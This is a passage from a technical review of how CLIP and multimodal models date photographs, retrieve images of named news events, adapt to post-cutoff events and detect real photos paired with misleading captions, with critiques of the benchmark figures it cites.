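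The 6.65 figure may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy. Barancová and colleagues balanced the training and test pictures by year but don't mention keeping pictures from the same assignment in the same set. If one frame of a ceremony was in the training set and another was in the test set, the classifier could date the second by its resemblance to the first.

In earlier tests, models only had to identify the decade. *OrdinalCLIP* (2022) reports that CLIP chose the correct decade for 26 per cent of colour photographs from the 1930s to the 1970s, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five decades. The paper's own model, trained on dated examples, reached 56 per cent, and the model in *Learning-to-Rank Meets Language* (2023) reached 67 per cent.

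People find the task hard too. In a study that Barancová and colleagues cite, participants were off by 10.9 years on photographs from 1930 to 1999. In *Guess the Age of Photos*, Yucedag (2025) turned pictures from the same collection into an online game. Players could tell which of two photographs was older 65.9 per cent of the time, but their accuracy at naming a year was 25.6 per cent.

CLIP seems to date pictures much better when the periods are long. *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WikiTiLo, a set of 6,296 pictures from 30 countries, dating from 1826 to 2021. For each picture, a model has to choose the country, the region and one of four periods: before 1900, 1900 to 1950, 1950 to 2000, or after 2000. The table gives the range of scores for four zero-shot CLIP models and the average score for 12 people, who each judged 60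 pictures.

| Question | Choices | CLIP | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 4 | 76–79% | 67% |
| Country | 30 | 44–73% | 48% |
| Region | 8 | 64–88% | 62% |

Larger models were much better at recognising places but hardly any better at recognising periods. The period test is also easier than it looks, because half the pictures date from after 2000 and always giving that answer would score about 50 per cent. The researchers chose pictures with clear clues to time and place, and their prompts mentioned whether a picture was black and white or in colour. Converting the test pictures to greyscale clearly lowered CLIP's accuracy. With a trained layer added to each model, the best CLIP model reached 92.7 per cent on periods, but ResNet-50, an older image classifier trained without captions, reached 80.6 per cent.

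Multimodal language models can give the exact year more often, at least for well-known subjects. For *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,028 photographs from 1952 to 2025, including World Cups, summits, earthquakes and new phones. They removed street scenes without clear clues and pictures in which the year was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact year for 55.6 per cent of the photographs and was off by 1.9 years on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the exact year for 41.0 per cent. These results probably reflect knowledge of events as well as of period styles, since a model that recognises a particular World Cup final can give its year.

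These models also share OpenCLIP's bias. GPT-5.2 correctly identified the older of two colour photographs 77 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the researchers turned the newer photograph grey.

### Two editions of the same parade

Period clues such as clothes, cars and image quality change too slowly to separate consecutive editions of a yearly parade. Suppose a dating model has the 6.65-year average error of the classifier in *Blind Dates*, and its errors follow a normal curve. Given a photograph and two possible years, it would choose correctly about 88 per cent of the time if the years were 20 apart, but only about 52 per cent of the time if they were consecutive.

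A clue that only narrows a picture's date to one decade raises the scores of all ten captions for an annual event's editions in that decade equally, so even the ideal similarity score can't distinguish between them.

The season doesn't help either, because both editions take place at the same time of year. *GT-Loc* (2025) describes a model that predicts the month and hour of a photograph from what it shows. One version, trained with CLIP's loss, had errors of 1.7 months and 3.5 hours, compared with an average of 3 months and 6 hours for random guesses. Bare trees and a low sun might therefore suggest that a march was in late autumn, but they look the same in November 2019 and November 2021.

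Something specific to one edition can settle the question, such as that year's poster, a new building on the route or a downpour that the newspapers reported. The model, or the person searching, then needs to know which year the detail belongs to. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) gets this kind of information from faces. The method recognises a person, looks up the birth year and adds the person's apparent age. A speaker born in 2003 who looks 18 points to 2021, but if the age estimate is two years too high, the right answer is 2019. (A later section covers date prediction on TARA, a set of news photographs.)

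### Events after the training data ends

A model can't have learned what an event looked like if its training data ended before the event happened. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on data up to 2020, and the Glasgow march was in November 2021. The summit's name and host city were public well before then, so the training captions may have included them, but not alongside photographs of the march. CLIP can still match images to "climate march" and "Glasgow" because it learned those words from other pictures, but it hasn't learned to link this march with its particular banners, stage or speakers.

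In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse CLIP models perform on material newer than their training data. They added dates to 12.7 billion web image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 and built a separate retrieval test for each year. The date is when a public web archive first recorded the pair, so an old photograph on a new page counts as new. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's models scored about 8 per cent lower than OpenCLIP models trained on more recent data. The two groups did about equally well on standard benchmarks, which contain no new events.

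The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID but small for pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In a separate classification test, the gap averaged about 1 per cent over all categories but was several times larger for motor vehicles. Models seem to become outdated slowly on everyday scenes, and most of the gap seems to come from new names and products.

The OpenCLIP models had an advantage because their training data came from the same web archive as the test pairs. Garg and colleagues therefore trained new models without those pairs and saw the same trend.

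A model's accuracy can also vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to its cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on telling true pairs of Reddit pictures and post titles from fake ones. Accuracy rose substantially across posts from 2012 to 2019, although all the posts predate the models' August 2024 cutoff. This problem affects the TiC-CLIP comparison less because it tests both groups of models on the same years.

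### Keeping a model up to date

One remedy is to train a new model from scratch every year on all the data so far, but this soon takes a lot of compute. If training on one year's data takes compute $C$, the second model takes $2C$, the third $3C$, and seven yearly models take $28C$ in total. Garg and colleagues compared this with continual training, which starts each year from the previous year's model and uses only $C$ per year, or $7C$ over seven years.

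The table shows results for one of their larger datasets. The three retrieval columns give average R@1, in per cent, on data from before, during and after the last year each model was trained on. The final column gives the last model's ImageNet accuracy.

| Yearly training | Compute | Earlier years | Same year | Later years | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1× | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
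| New and old data | 1× | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| New and old data, longer | 1.5× | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 | 53.0 |
| From scratch on all data | 4× | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 53.6 |

A model trained only on new data is about ten points less accurate on earlier years than one trained on old data as well. Continuing to train an existing model on both old and new data works nearly as well as retraining from scratch and takes a quarter of the compute. Replaying a fixed-size sample of old image-text pairs was nearly as good as replaying all of them, so an archive doesn't have to keep everything.

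None of the methods helps much with later years, where all four score between 41 and 42. These scores are lower than the same-year scores partly because they give more weight to early models, which had seen less data. But even the method that uses the most compute can't train on pictures of events that haven't happened yet, so a news archive would have to keep updating its model and re-embedding its collection.

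Filtering training data can make the problem worse. Garg and colleagues found that filtering image-text pairs from the web with an existing CLIP model keeps more old data than new, presumably because the filter gives low scores to things that weren't in its own training data. Models trained on data filtered partly this way did about 6 per cent better on standard tests but more than 5 per cent worse on the dated retrieval tests. LAION-5B's CLIP filter may have had the same effect.

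Later work studies smaller, more frequent updates. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) updates a CLIP model in 20 steps, drawing about a third of each step's data from the original training set, a third from new material and a third from earlier updates. *T-QPM* (2026) leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and retrains only a small added module on pictures from ten successive periods. This avoids recomputing the stored embeddings, but they may already lack details that matter for a new event.

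*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) also keeps the encoders frozen and revises each concept whose meaning has changed, using four labelled examples by default. An archive could try something similar the day after a march, but someone would first have to find a few photographs and confirm that they show that march.

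## How often does CLIP find the image of one particular event?

In a search of 415,324 news images, CLIP ranked the right one first for 16 per cent of captions about particular events. A random guess would be right about once in 400,000 tries, so CLIP clearly gets a lot of useful information from the caption. But the 16 per cent is not the share of events that CLIP recognises, because the captions describe the scene as well as the event, and the benchmark counts every other photograph of the same event as wrong.

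### Finding one news photograph

*OpenEvents V1* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects these images along with 202,803 articles from CNN (2011 to 2022) and the *Guardian* (2019 to 2025). Just over half the images are news, and much of the rest is sport.

Software drafted the captions in four steps. Molmo, an openly available multimodal language model, described what each picture shows. A language model then wrote questions about the background, such as where and when the event happened, who took part and how it ended. It answered them from the article published with the picture, or wrote "no information" if the article didn't contain the answer. Finally, it combined the description and the answers into a paragraph. Human reviewers corrected or discarded captions with serious errors.

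An illustration in the first version of *OpenEvents V1* uses the Glasgow march. Its caption mentions the 2021 summit and more than 100,000 marchers, but a close-up of a few placards could not show how many people marched.

The public test has 6,000 captions, each with one correct image. Average precision for a caption is therefore 1 divided by the rank of the correct image, so a correct image in fourth place scores 0.25.

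| Method | mAP | Right image first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.247 | 15.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.185 | 18.5% |
| Article search, Flan-T5 summaries | 0.213 | 13.8% |
| Article search, BART summaries | 0.284 | 18.6% |
| Article search, Pegasus summaries | 0.287 | 19.3% |
| Flan-T5 article search, then CLIP | 0.280 | 19.9% |
| BART article search, then CLIP | 0.323 | 22.3% |
| Pegasus article search, then CLIP | 0.322 | 21.7% |

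The OpenCLIP row must contain a mistake. Its two figures are identical to four decimal places, which could happen only if OpenCLIP always ranked the right image either first or too low to add anything to the score. Its NDCG, another ranking measure, would then also be 0.185, but it is 0.270. CLIP's NDCG is 0.341, so CLIP probably did better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data was closer to journalism, but a difference in model size could also explain the gap, and they don't give the sizes of the two models.

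Article search compares the caption only with text. A language model (Flan-T5, BART or Pegasus) summarises every article, and Sentence-BERT, a text encoder, finds the summary closest to the caption. The program then returns that article's images in their original order. In the last three rows, CLIP reorders those images by how well they match the caption. The best system therefore finds the event by matching text and uses CLIP mostly to choose among the pictures published with it.

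Nguyen and colleagues write that article search consistently beats direct image search, but with Flan-T5 summaries it did worse than CLIP. The paper's second version leaves all these results unchanged and adds a task in which a model has to find the article that goes with an image. CLIP's mAP there is 0.350 and OpenCLIP's 0.314. (A later section covers systems that have since scored higher on image search, including entries to the EVENTA 2025 challenge.)

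### Why text search helps on one benchmark and hurts on another

Nguyen and colleagues' captions probably favour article search, because the facts in each caption come from the article that the program has to find. The caption and the summary therefore both condense the same text. An editor looking for a photograph would rarely type anything so close to the article.

Some captions also exceed CLIP's 77-token limit. One, about the funeral of a Dutch volunteer linesman, has nearly 100 words, so a good part of it is cut off. This may do little harm to retrieval here, because the caption ends by describing the community's sorrow and unity, which does little to identify the funeral.

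The captions also favour CLIP because each one describes its picture in detail. CLIP could pick out a photograph of the Glasgow march by a yellow banner or a child on someone's shoulders, without identifying which march it shows.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *EDIS*, used published captions instead. EDIS (Entity-Driven Image Search) contains 1,040,919 news and web images, each with a headline. Its queries are captions from two sets of news photographs, VisualNews and TARA, and name four entities on average, compared with 0.18 in COCO. (*NewsRECON* (2026) uses TARA to test predictions of date and place.)

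CLIP compares each query with the image and the headline, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores. R@1 here is the share of all correct images that are ranked first. Many queries have several correct images, so even a perfect system would score 61.0.

| Method | R@1, 25,000 candidates | mAP | R@1, one million candidates | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, headlines only | 8.2 | 0.248 | 5.0 | 0.124 |
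| CLIP, images and headlines | 30.1 | 0.572 | 13.7 | 0.280 |
| Keyword search of headlines, then CLIP | 13.5 | 0.325 | 6.3 | 0.159 |
| mBLIP, fine-tuned on EDIS | 27.8 | 0.562 | 12.3 | 0.274 |

On the full collection, CLIP reaches 22 per cent of the highest possible R@1. Its score falls by more than half when a keyword search of the headlines comes first and CLIP reranks the results. On OpenEvents V1, however, the best system searched text first.

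Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. A headline contains much less information than an article. Liu and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of queries that most resembled the associated text, so that models would have to rely on the pictures. They also removed the 15 per cent of queries whose pictures matched worst according to CLIP itself, which they acknowledge may have favoured CLIP. We therefore can't tell from these two benchmarks whether CLIP or text search is better at finding events.

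Even mBLIP, which merges each image and headline into a single vector, confuses events involving the same people. For a query naming John Podesta, an adviser to Hillary Clinton, its first two results showed a different person at a different event, and the third showed Podesta at the wrong event.

### Finding video of a named event

*MultiVENT 2.0* (Kriz, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) is a video-search benchmark with more than 218,000 online videos, about half of them for testing. Professional linguists wrote over 3,900 queries for it about particular events. One query is "2022 Lotus Garden China Telecom Building fire", which refers to a skyscraper fire in the Chinese city of Changsha. The equivalent query in MSR-VTT, the standard video-search benchmark, is "A fire is burning".

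A multilingual version of CLIP that combines the embeddings of ten frames from each video had an R@10 of 0.827 on MSR-VTT but only 0.333 on MultiVENT 2.0.

These two figures measure slightly different things. An event may have many relevant videos, and R@10 on MultiVENT 2.0 appears to be the share of them found in the top ten results. The average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant video is 0.429. If only a third of queries had a relevant video in the top ten, that average could be at most 0.394, so at least 37 per cent of queries must have one.

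The two benchmarks differ in their videos as well as their queries. MSR-VTT has 10,000 clips of 10 to 30 seconds, while the MultiVENT 2.0 test collection has about 109,800 videos, mainly in six languages, and the benchmark's videos average 145 seconds. On MultiVENT 2.0, multilingual CLIP scored 0.331 on English videos but 0.074 on Chinese and 0.070 on Korean ones. InternVideo2, a video model that beat multilingual CLIP on MSR-VTT, scored 0.851 there but 0.004 on MultiVENT 2.0. The drop between benchmarks therefore reflects video length, language and collection size as well as the use of named events.

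The next table shows the results for each event. The first column of scores uses only the frames. The others use multilingual CLIP's text encoder to compare the query with a transcript of the speech, text read from the frames, or the video's human-written description. Kriz and colleagues don't name the measure, but the scores are consistent with their overall NDCG@10 figures.

| Event | Frames | Speech | On-screen text | Written description |
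|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social events | 0.486 | 0.214 | 0.287 | 0.443 |
| Sport | 0.441 | 0.267 | 0.284 | 0.335 |
| Science | 0.373 | 0.320 | 0.228 | 0.302 |
| Disasters | 0.334 | 0.242 | 0.208 | 0.343 |
| Other politics | 0.334 | 0.290 | 0.186 | 0.227 |
| Protests | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.244 | 0.260 |
| Elections | 0.215 | 0.111 | 0.153 | 0.173 |
| Other | 0.259 | 0.321 | 0.218 | 0.211 |

Frames do best in six of the eight groups. Elections may be hard because polling stations and rallies look similar, but the groups also differ in how many similar videos the collection contains.

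The best source of information depends more clearly on who made the video. In professional news broadcasts, speech scores 0.318 and frames 0.201, presumably because a reporter says what happened and where. In unedited footage of an event, speech scores only 0.021 and on-screen text 0.006. Frames score 0.198, almost the same as in news broadcasts, and written descriptions score highest, at 0.307. Someone filming the Glasgow march on a phone has no reason to say "Glasgow", but may well type it when uploading the video.

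Some queries ask about things that the frames may not show. For part of the collection, the linguists wrote one query each from a video's speech, its on-screen text and its description. Frames scored 0.227 on the speech queries and 0.232 on the on-screen-text queries. Even on queries that only named a video's main event, frames from the same part of the collection scored just 0.294. Queries about speech and on-screen text therefore lower the average somewhat, but don't account for most of the difficulty.

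### Headlines that describe the picture

The NewsImages task at MediaEval, a yearly set of research challenges, tests a looser connection between words and pictures. A system gets a news article and must find the image published with it. The 2023 edition had two test sets of 1,500 articles each from news websites, called GDELT-P1 and GDELT-P2, and one of 3,000 from RT.

Wang, Liang and Larson, in *Investigating the Performance of the CLIP Model and Concept Matching*, tested three kinds of query with OpenCLIP: the whole headline, only its nouns and names, and the additional text supplied with each article. This additional text was a list of entities for the GDELT sets and a short extract for RT. The table gives R@10 as a percentage.

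| Query | GDELT-P1 | GDELT-P2 | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 71.4 | 65.5 | 34.5 |
| Nouns and names from the headline | 57.7 | 53.9 | 26.6 |
| List of entities or text extract | 35.2 | 28.3 | 0.7 |

The 0.7 is probably the result of a processing error. With 3,000 images, random guessing would put the right image in the top 100 about 3.3 per cent of the time, and this run did so 3.9 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search on 3,000 training articles, R@10 was 28.4.

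The entity lists don't rule out that CLIP uses names. One list, for an article about a new laboratory tower in London, consists of the names of the architects and the developer, plus a stray "khan" and the word "clients". The headline mentions a 23-storey tower at Canary Wharf, which is a better description and a better clue to the place.

Wang and colleagues then looked through articles whose picture ranked first and articles whose picture ranked outside the top 100. Their impression was that matching works better when the text literally describes the picture, or when words in the picture also appear in the text. They didn't measure this, but it agrees with CLIPScore's failures on captions that can't be checked from the photograph.

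CLIP can find the right picture for a literal headline without recognising the event. Any photograph of a bison, for example, would match well with a headline about a second woman attacked by a bison in a national park. The publisher may have used a file photograph, so even the correct picture may not show the event.

In *Prompt-based Alignment of Headlines and Images Using OpenCLIP*, Heitz, Chan and colleagues tried to make headlines more like the captions in CLIP's training data. They removed common words and punctuation, had a language model rewrite the text as a descriptive statement, or replaced it with tags or a ranked list of names. The original headlines scored highest on all three test sets, with an average R@10 of 62.0 per cent, compared with 56.3 for the rewritten text and 50.3 for the list of names. Rewriting an article as a general statement may remove the few details that distinguish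 its picture from others.

The RT results are harder to interpret because some of the text looks like machine translation from German. Heitz and colleagues also point out that RT and GDELT-P2 include AI-generated images, which can illustrate an event but can't be a record of it.

### Correct results that count as errors

If a collection holds twelve photographs of the Glasgow march but a benchmark accepts only one, even a system that recognises the march perfectly will score badly. Suppose it puts all twelve at the top in random order. Its expected average precision is

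$$\frac{1}{12}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{12}\right)\approx 0.26$$

This is close to CLIP's mAP of 0.247 on OpenEvents V1. That score alone can't show how often CLIP's wrong answers are images of the right event, though CLIP surely doesn't recognise events perfectly. Heitz and colleagues make the same objection to NewsImages, because an editor could have chosen any of several suitable pictures.

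Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, measured how large this effect can be by searching SVO-Probes, a collection of everyday scenes, with 100 captions such as "A person walks down a road towards a motorcycle." CLIP's top image was correct for 10 per cent of the captions according to the benchmark's labels, and for 64 per cent according to a person who checked the images. Across six models and both directions of search, accuracy ranged from 6 to 21 per cent using the labels and from 54 to 90 per cent using human judgement.

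The correction is probably smaller for named events, because only photographs of one march can be right for a query about that march, while hundreds may be right for a query about someone walking towards a motorcycle. The size of the difference depends on how many pictures of each event the archive holds.

EDIS allows several correct images per query. An image counts as correct for R@1 and mAP only if it shows the right event and, together with its headline, includes every entity in the query. If the query names two politicians and the image and headline include only one, the image counts as wrong. About 62 per cent of the 200,000 images that Liu and colleagues collected from Google showed the right event but lacked at least one entity. Only about 15 per cent showed a different event or none of the named entities.

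To fill gaps in their labels, Kriz and colleagues had linguists judge more videos from multilingual CLIP's top ten results. Of the top-ranked videos that nobody had judged before, 43 per cent were very relevant, 13 per cent somewhat relevant and 44 per cent irrelevant. More than half had therefore been counted as errors despite being at least partly right. At rank ten, 79 per cent of the newly judged videos were irrelevant. These figures exclude videos that already had a label, so the 44 per cent isn't the model's overall error rate.

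After this work, 39 per cent of the videos in multilingual CLIP's top ten had a label, up from 16 per cent. The rest still count as irrelevant, which lowers its score. But other models are at a greater disadvantage, because nobody judged the videos that only they found. Beňová and colleagues estimated this effect in their own test, where ignoring the labels for items that only one model had found would lower that model's share of correct top results by 6 to 23 percentage points. The rival model LanguageBind, which scored 0.355 to multilingual CLIP's 0.333 on MultiVENT 2.0, may therefore be further ahead than it appears.

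### Collection size and look-alikes

A larger collection makes any search harder, whether or not the query names an event. The most direct evidence comes from EDIS, where CLIP's R@1 falls from 30.1 to 13.7 when the same queries are run against a million candidates instead of about 25,000. The earlier figure of 87 per cent for Meta CLIP 2 on VisualNews came from a choice among only 1,000 pictures, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do on EDIS, even though many EDIS queries come from the same source.

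Retrieval accuracy also depends on what the extra pictures show. Beňová and colleagues found that the right item outranked 50 random items 67 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the direction of search. The right image outranked ten wrong images that other models had retrieved for the same caption only 45 to 60 per cent of the time. Across both directions, ten such look-alikes were as hard to outrank as 209 to 431 random items.

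Adding ten photographs of other climate marches to an archive could therefore make the Glasgow march as hard to find as adding several hundred random pictures would. The experiment used general scenes, so the exact ratio may differ for events.

### What a controlled test would need

A test of whether CLIP can identify a particular event has to keep the scene type fixed. It could use 50 climate marches in different cities and years, with 20 photographs of each. A model that recognises marches but can't tell them apart would put a correct photograph first 2 per cent of the time. The queries should differ only in the place and date, and every photograph of the right march should count as correct. The labels should come from a reliable record, such as the photographer's notes, because a person looking at a blurred crowd can't judge which march it is.

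The test would also need a plain query, "climate march", for comparison. If adding "Glasgow, November 2021" doesn't move the Glasgow photographs up the ranking, the extra words haven't helped. Separate results for photographs with a readable place name, with a landmark and with neither would show which clues the model uses. Success on the last group would suggest that the model had memorised the photographs or used some less obvious clue. Including marches held after the training data ends would help distinguish these explanations.

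Having CLIP choose between one Glasgow and one London photograph wouldn't be enough to test whether it can find the right one in a full search. Beňová and colleagues found no link between making such a choice correctly and getting a correct top result in a full search, although with 100 queries they could have missed a moderate one. A good test would run the same queries twice, first on photographs of the marches alone and then with a million other pictures added.

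No published benchmark appears to do all this for CLIP. EDIS contains many images that share names with a query but show a different event. These would be useful here, but Liu and colleagues don't report results on them separately. *Multimodal Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Using Linear Semantic Transfer and Mixed-Modality Ensembles* (Nath et al., 2024) studies the related problem of whether two passages of text refer to the same event. It adds images to the texts, but some are AI-generated and so can't be evidence of which event took place.

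The closest existing test is DISBench, introduced in *DeepImageSearch* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It uses the photo collections of 57 Flickr users, with about 1,900 pictures each. In one example, someone wants the photographs from a concert that show only the lead singer on stage, and remembers that the venue had a blue-and-white logo. The logo appears in other photographs of the same concert, and the wanted ones look like pictures from several other concerts. Annotators kept a query only if the collection contained such look-alikes, and 122 of 2,000 candidate queries passed all their checks.

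Deng and colleagues tested three recent embedding models, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The top-ranked photograph was correct for 11 to 12 per cent of queries, and the top ten contained 24 to 30 per cent of the correct photographs, compared with about 0.5 per cent for ten random pictures. The models seem to find the right type of scene, but Deng and colleagues argue that any success beyond that is largely luck.

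DISBench's annotators chose queries that direct matching shouldn't be able to answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary event searches fail. It also leaves out CLIP, and only 47 per cent of its queries concern a single event, while the rest involve several. Deng and colleagues gave a Gemini model search tools, including one for reading the photographs' dates and locations. On single-event queries, the model scored 42.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Without the tool for dates and locations, its score fell to 31.0.

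## Can CLIP detect a real photo attached to the wrong event?

CLIP's similarity score can often show that a caption belongs to a different kind of picture, but it is little help when the caption describes the right kind of scene and gives the wrong place or date. A real photo with a misleading caption is called an out-of-context image. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites a survey in which such images made up more than 40 per cent of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined in 2023.

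*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) illustrates the problem with an aerial photograph of the July 2018 flood in Mabi, part of the Japanese city of Kurashiki. An invented caption describes it as a 2025 flood in "City A". The photograph is genuine and the word "flood" fits, so only the event is wrong.

Even the ideal score can't separate the true caption from the false one if nothing in the photograph narrows down the place, as with the blurred protest crowd. Suppose instead that the training data covers 200 equally common floods, and the roofs and street layout narrow the possibilities to 20 floods in Japan. The true caption then gains $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, or 0.023 in cosine similarity, but so does a false caption that names another of those 20 floods. An ideal model would give a very low score to a caption that named a European city, but the half-truth tests showed that CLIP's score often rises when a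 caption adds a false detail.

A detector also has only one caption to judge, so it needs a cut-off score. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) reports median scores for true captions of 0.27 in one collection and 0.31 in another. This 0.04 difference is larger than the 0.023 difference in the flood example, so a high score does not prove that a caption names the right event.

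### Mismatched pairs in NewsCLIPpings

In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built a large test from photographs and captions published by the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. Every caption appears twice, once with its own picture and once with a picture from another story, so the caption alone doesn't reveal whether the pairing is correct.

Luo and colleagues used four methods to choose a mismatched picture for a caption. The first took the picture with the highest CLIP score for the caption. The second used CLIP to find the most similar caption and took its picture. The third looked for the same person in a different setting. The fourth used a network trained to recognise types of places to find the most similar scene, and left out captions that name people. The caption and picture had to come from stories published at least 30 days apart and, except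 in the same-person set, the stories could share no names. For a caption about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the tsunami, these methods returned pictures of a flood in New York, the president of a Japanese company and a Chilean highway wrecked by an earthquake.

CLIP picked the right news picture over four random ones 97.4 per cent of the time. To make the task harder, Luo and colleagues filtered the pairs until the wrong picture scored at least as high as the right one for half the captions. This filtering fixes plain CLIP's accuracy at choosing between the two pictures at 50 per cent, so that figure does not measure its ability.

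They then fine-tuned a separate CLIP ViT-B/32 model for each set to label each pair as true or false. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Source of the wrong picture | All pairs | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CLIP score for the caption | 67.0 | 75.4 | 58.5 |
| Most similar caption | 69.4 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| Same person, different setting | 61.0 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
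| Most similar scene | 68.2 | 78.4 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix of all four | 60.2 | 70.1 | 50.4 |

Recognising a face doesn't help when both pictures show the same person. VisualBERT, a model pretrained on captions without names, scored 59 per cent on that set, close to CLIP's 61.

The similar-scene set comes closest to testing whether CLIP confuses two events, but it would probably separate two floods less well than the 68 per cent result suggests. A model can tell that a photograph of the Chilean highway doesn't show a nuclear plant without recognising either event. Fine-tuned CLIP also missed some visible clues. It accepted a photograph of two people for a caption about marches in 1965, although the picture showed no crowd.

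People did about as well as CLIP on this task. Luo and colleagues asked five people to judge each of 200 pairs without a search engine. The participants were right 65.6 per cent of the time on average, while a CLIP model trained on all the sets together scored 66.5 per cent. They accepted 96 per cent of the true pairs but identified only 35 per cent of the false ones. Their accuracy was 59 per cent when they said a search engine would have helped, and 76 per cent otherwise.

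Some similar benchmarks are much easier because their makers altered the captions. On one of these, Luo and colleagues chose the right article up to 96 per cent of the time with a model that used only the names, not the picture. *NepOOC-M* (2026) introduces a Nepali-English benchmark and reports that text alone is often enough to solve it, largely because of how it was built.

### What simple similarities can achieve

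Later detectors also search the web for evidence. They look up the picture to find text published with it, and the caption to find related pictures. One of the first systems to do this, in 2022, reached 84.7 per cent accuracy on the mixed NewsCLIPpings set, and RED-DOT, a more elaborate system, reached 90.3 per cent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues matched RED-DOT with a much simpler method, MUSE. It uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to compute the cosine similarity of every pair among four items: the picture, the caption, the closest web picture and the closest web text. A small neural network then uses only these six numbers to label the caption true or false, with 90.0 per cent accuracy. Another version of MUSE stayed accurate when trained on only 710 examples. AITR, which combines the six numbers with the embeddings in a larger network, reached 93.3 per cent.

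The similarity between picture and caption alone gave a score of 80.7 per cent, far above the 60 per cent in the table. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues filtered the pairs with ViT-B/32, which made that model's scores uninformative but not necessarily those of ViT-L/14. This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the other CLIP versions they fine-tuned scored above 66 per cent on the mixed set.

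The web evidence helps partly because a search for a true pair often returns the original article or a closely related one, as NewsCLIPpings uses stories from four large news organisations. The detector can then identify the pair as true just by matching it to that evidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore argue that such systems rely on shortcuts and don't check facts.

They tested this on VERITE, a collection of 1,000 real cases made up of 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned ones and 324 out-of-context ones. "Out-of-context" has a narrower meaning here, which is that the caption may be true but belongs to a different picture. A miscaptioned image has a caption that closely relates to the picture but misstates something such as the person, date or event. The false caption for the Mabi flood is of this kind. The table gives the median similarities.

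| Pairs | Picture and caption | Picture and web picture | Caption and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, true | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| NewsCLIPpings, mismatched | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, true | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, out-of-context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| VERITE, miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Miscaptioned pairs look almost the same as true ones in the first two columns. In the last column, false captions match the web text better than true captions do, perhaps because other websites repeat the false claim.

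MUSE correctly classified 80.5 per cent of true and out-of-context pairs, and AITR 81.0 per cent, but each detected only about 70 per cent of the out-of-context ones. On true and miscaptioned pairs, they scored 51.2 and 51.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. They accepted roughly seven out of eight miscaptioned images as true.

This failure doesn't prove that CLIP's embeddings lack the necessary information, because both detectors were trained on NewsCLIPpings, which contains no altered captions. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend adding examples with altered captions, and *Latent Reconstruction from Generated Data for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2025) has since introduced MisCaption This!, a training set of miscaptioned images.

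### Training on altered names

*Assessing News Thumbnail Representativeness* (Yoon, Yoon and Park, 2024) used altered names to train CLIP for a related task. Its test set, NewsTT, has 1,000 thumbnails, the small preview pictures shown with links to news articles. Three annotators judged whether each thumbnail showed at least one of the people or organisations the story was about, and 817 thumbnails did.

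For training, Yoon and colleagues took BBC pictures and article summaries and hid the names of people in each summary. A language model filled the gaps with other words, so a sentence about Biden might become one about Trump. The altered summaries served as hard negatives in the contrastive loss, alongside the summaries of other articles.

| Training | F1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no extra training | 0.763 | 0.409 |
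| BBC pictures and summaries | 0.767 | 0.459 |
| The same, with altered personal names | 0.815 | 0.491 |

Almost all the gain in F1 came from the altered names. The paper doesn't say whether F1 covers only the class of thumbnails that show someone from the story. If it does, answering "yes" every time would score 0.90, because most thumbnails are in that class. The rank correlation, which measures how well the similarity score agrees with the annotators' labels, is better evidence of progress because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. More than half of its rise came from ordinary training on news.

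Training with altered names of countries, cities and states gave an F1 of only 0.762, no better than plain CLIP. Such training could still help with events, because the test only measures whether the right person is in the picture, not where or when it was taken, so a photograph of Biden at the wrong summit would count as a good match.

### Recovering a picture's true context

COVE first tries to establish what the picture really shows, and only then judges the caption. A reverse image search looks for web pages that carry the same picture. CLIP compares the picture with the names and images of Wikipedia entries, and a multimodal language model describes what is visible. From this evidence, the language model Llama 3 fills in seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. If the date or location is missing, it looks for clues in Wikipedia. For instance, the people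 and event it has already identified may point to a date. Llama 3 then compares the caption with the completed record. (Some captions never reach this step because a close match with a web picture or caption settles them.)

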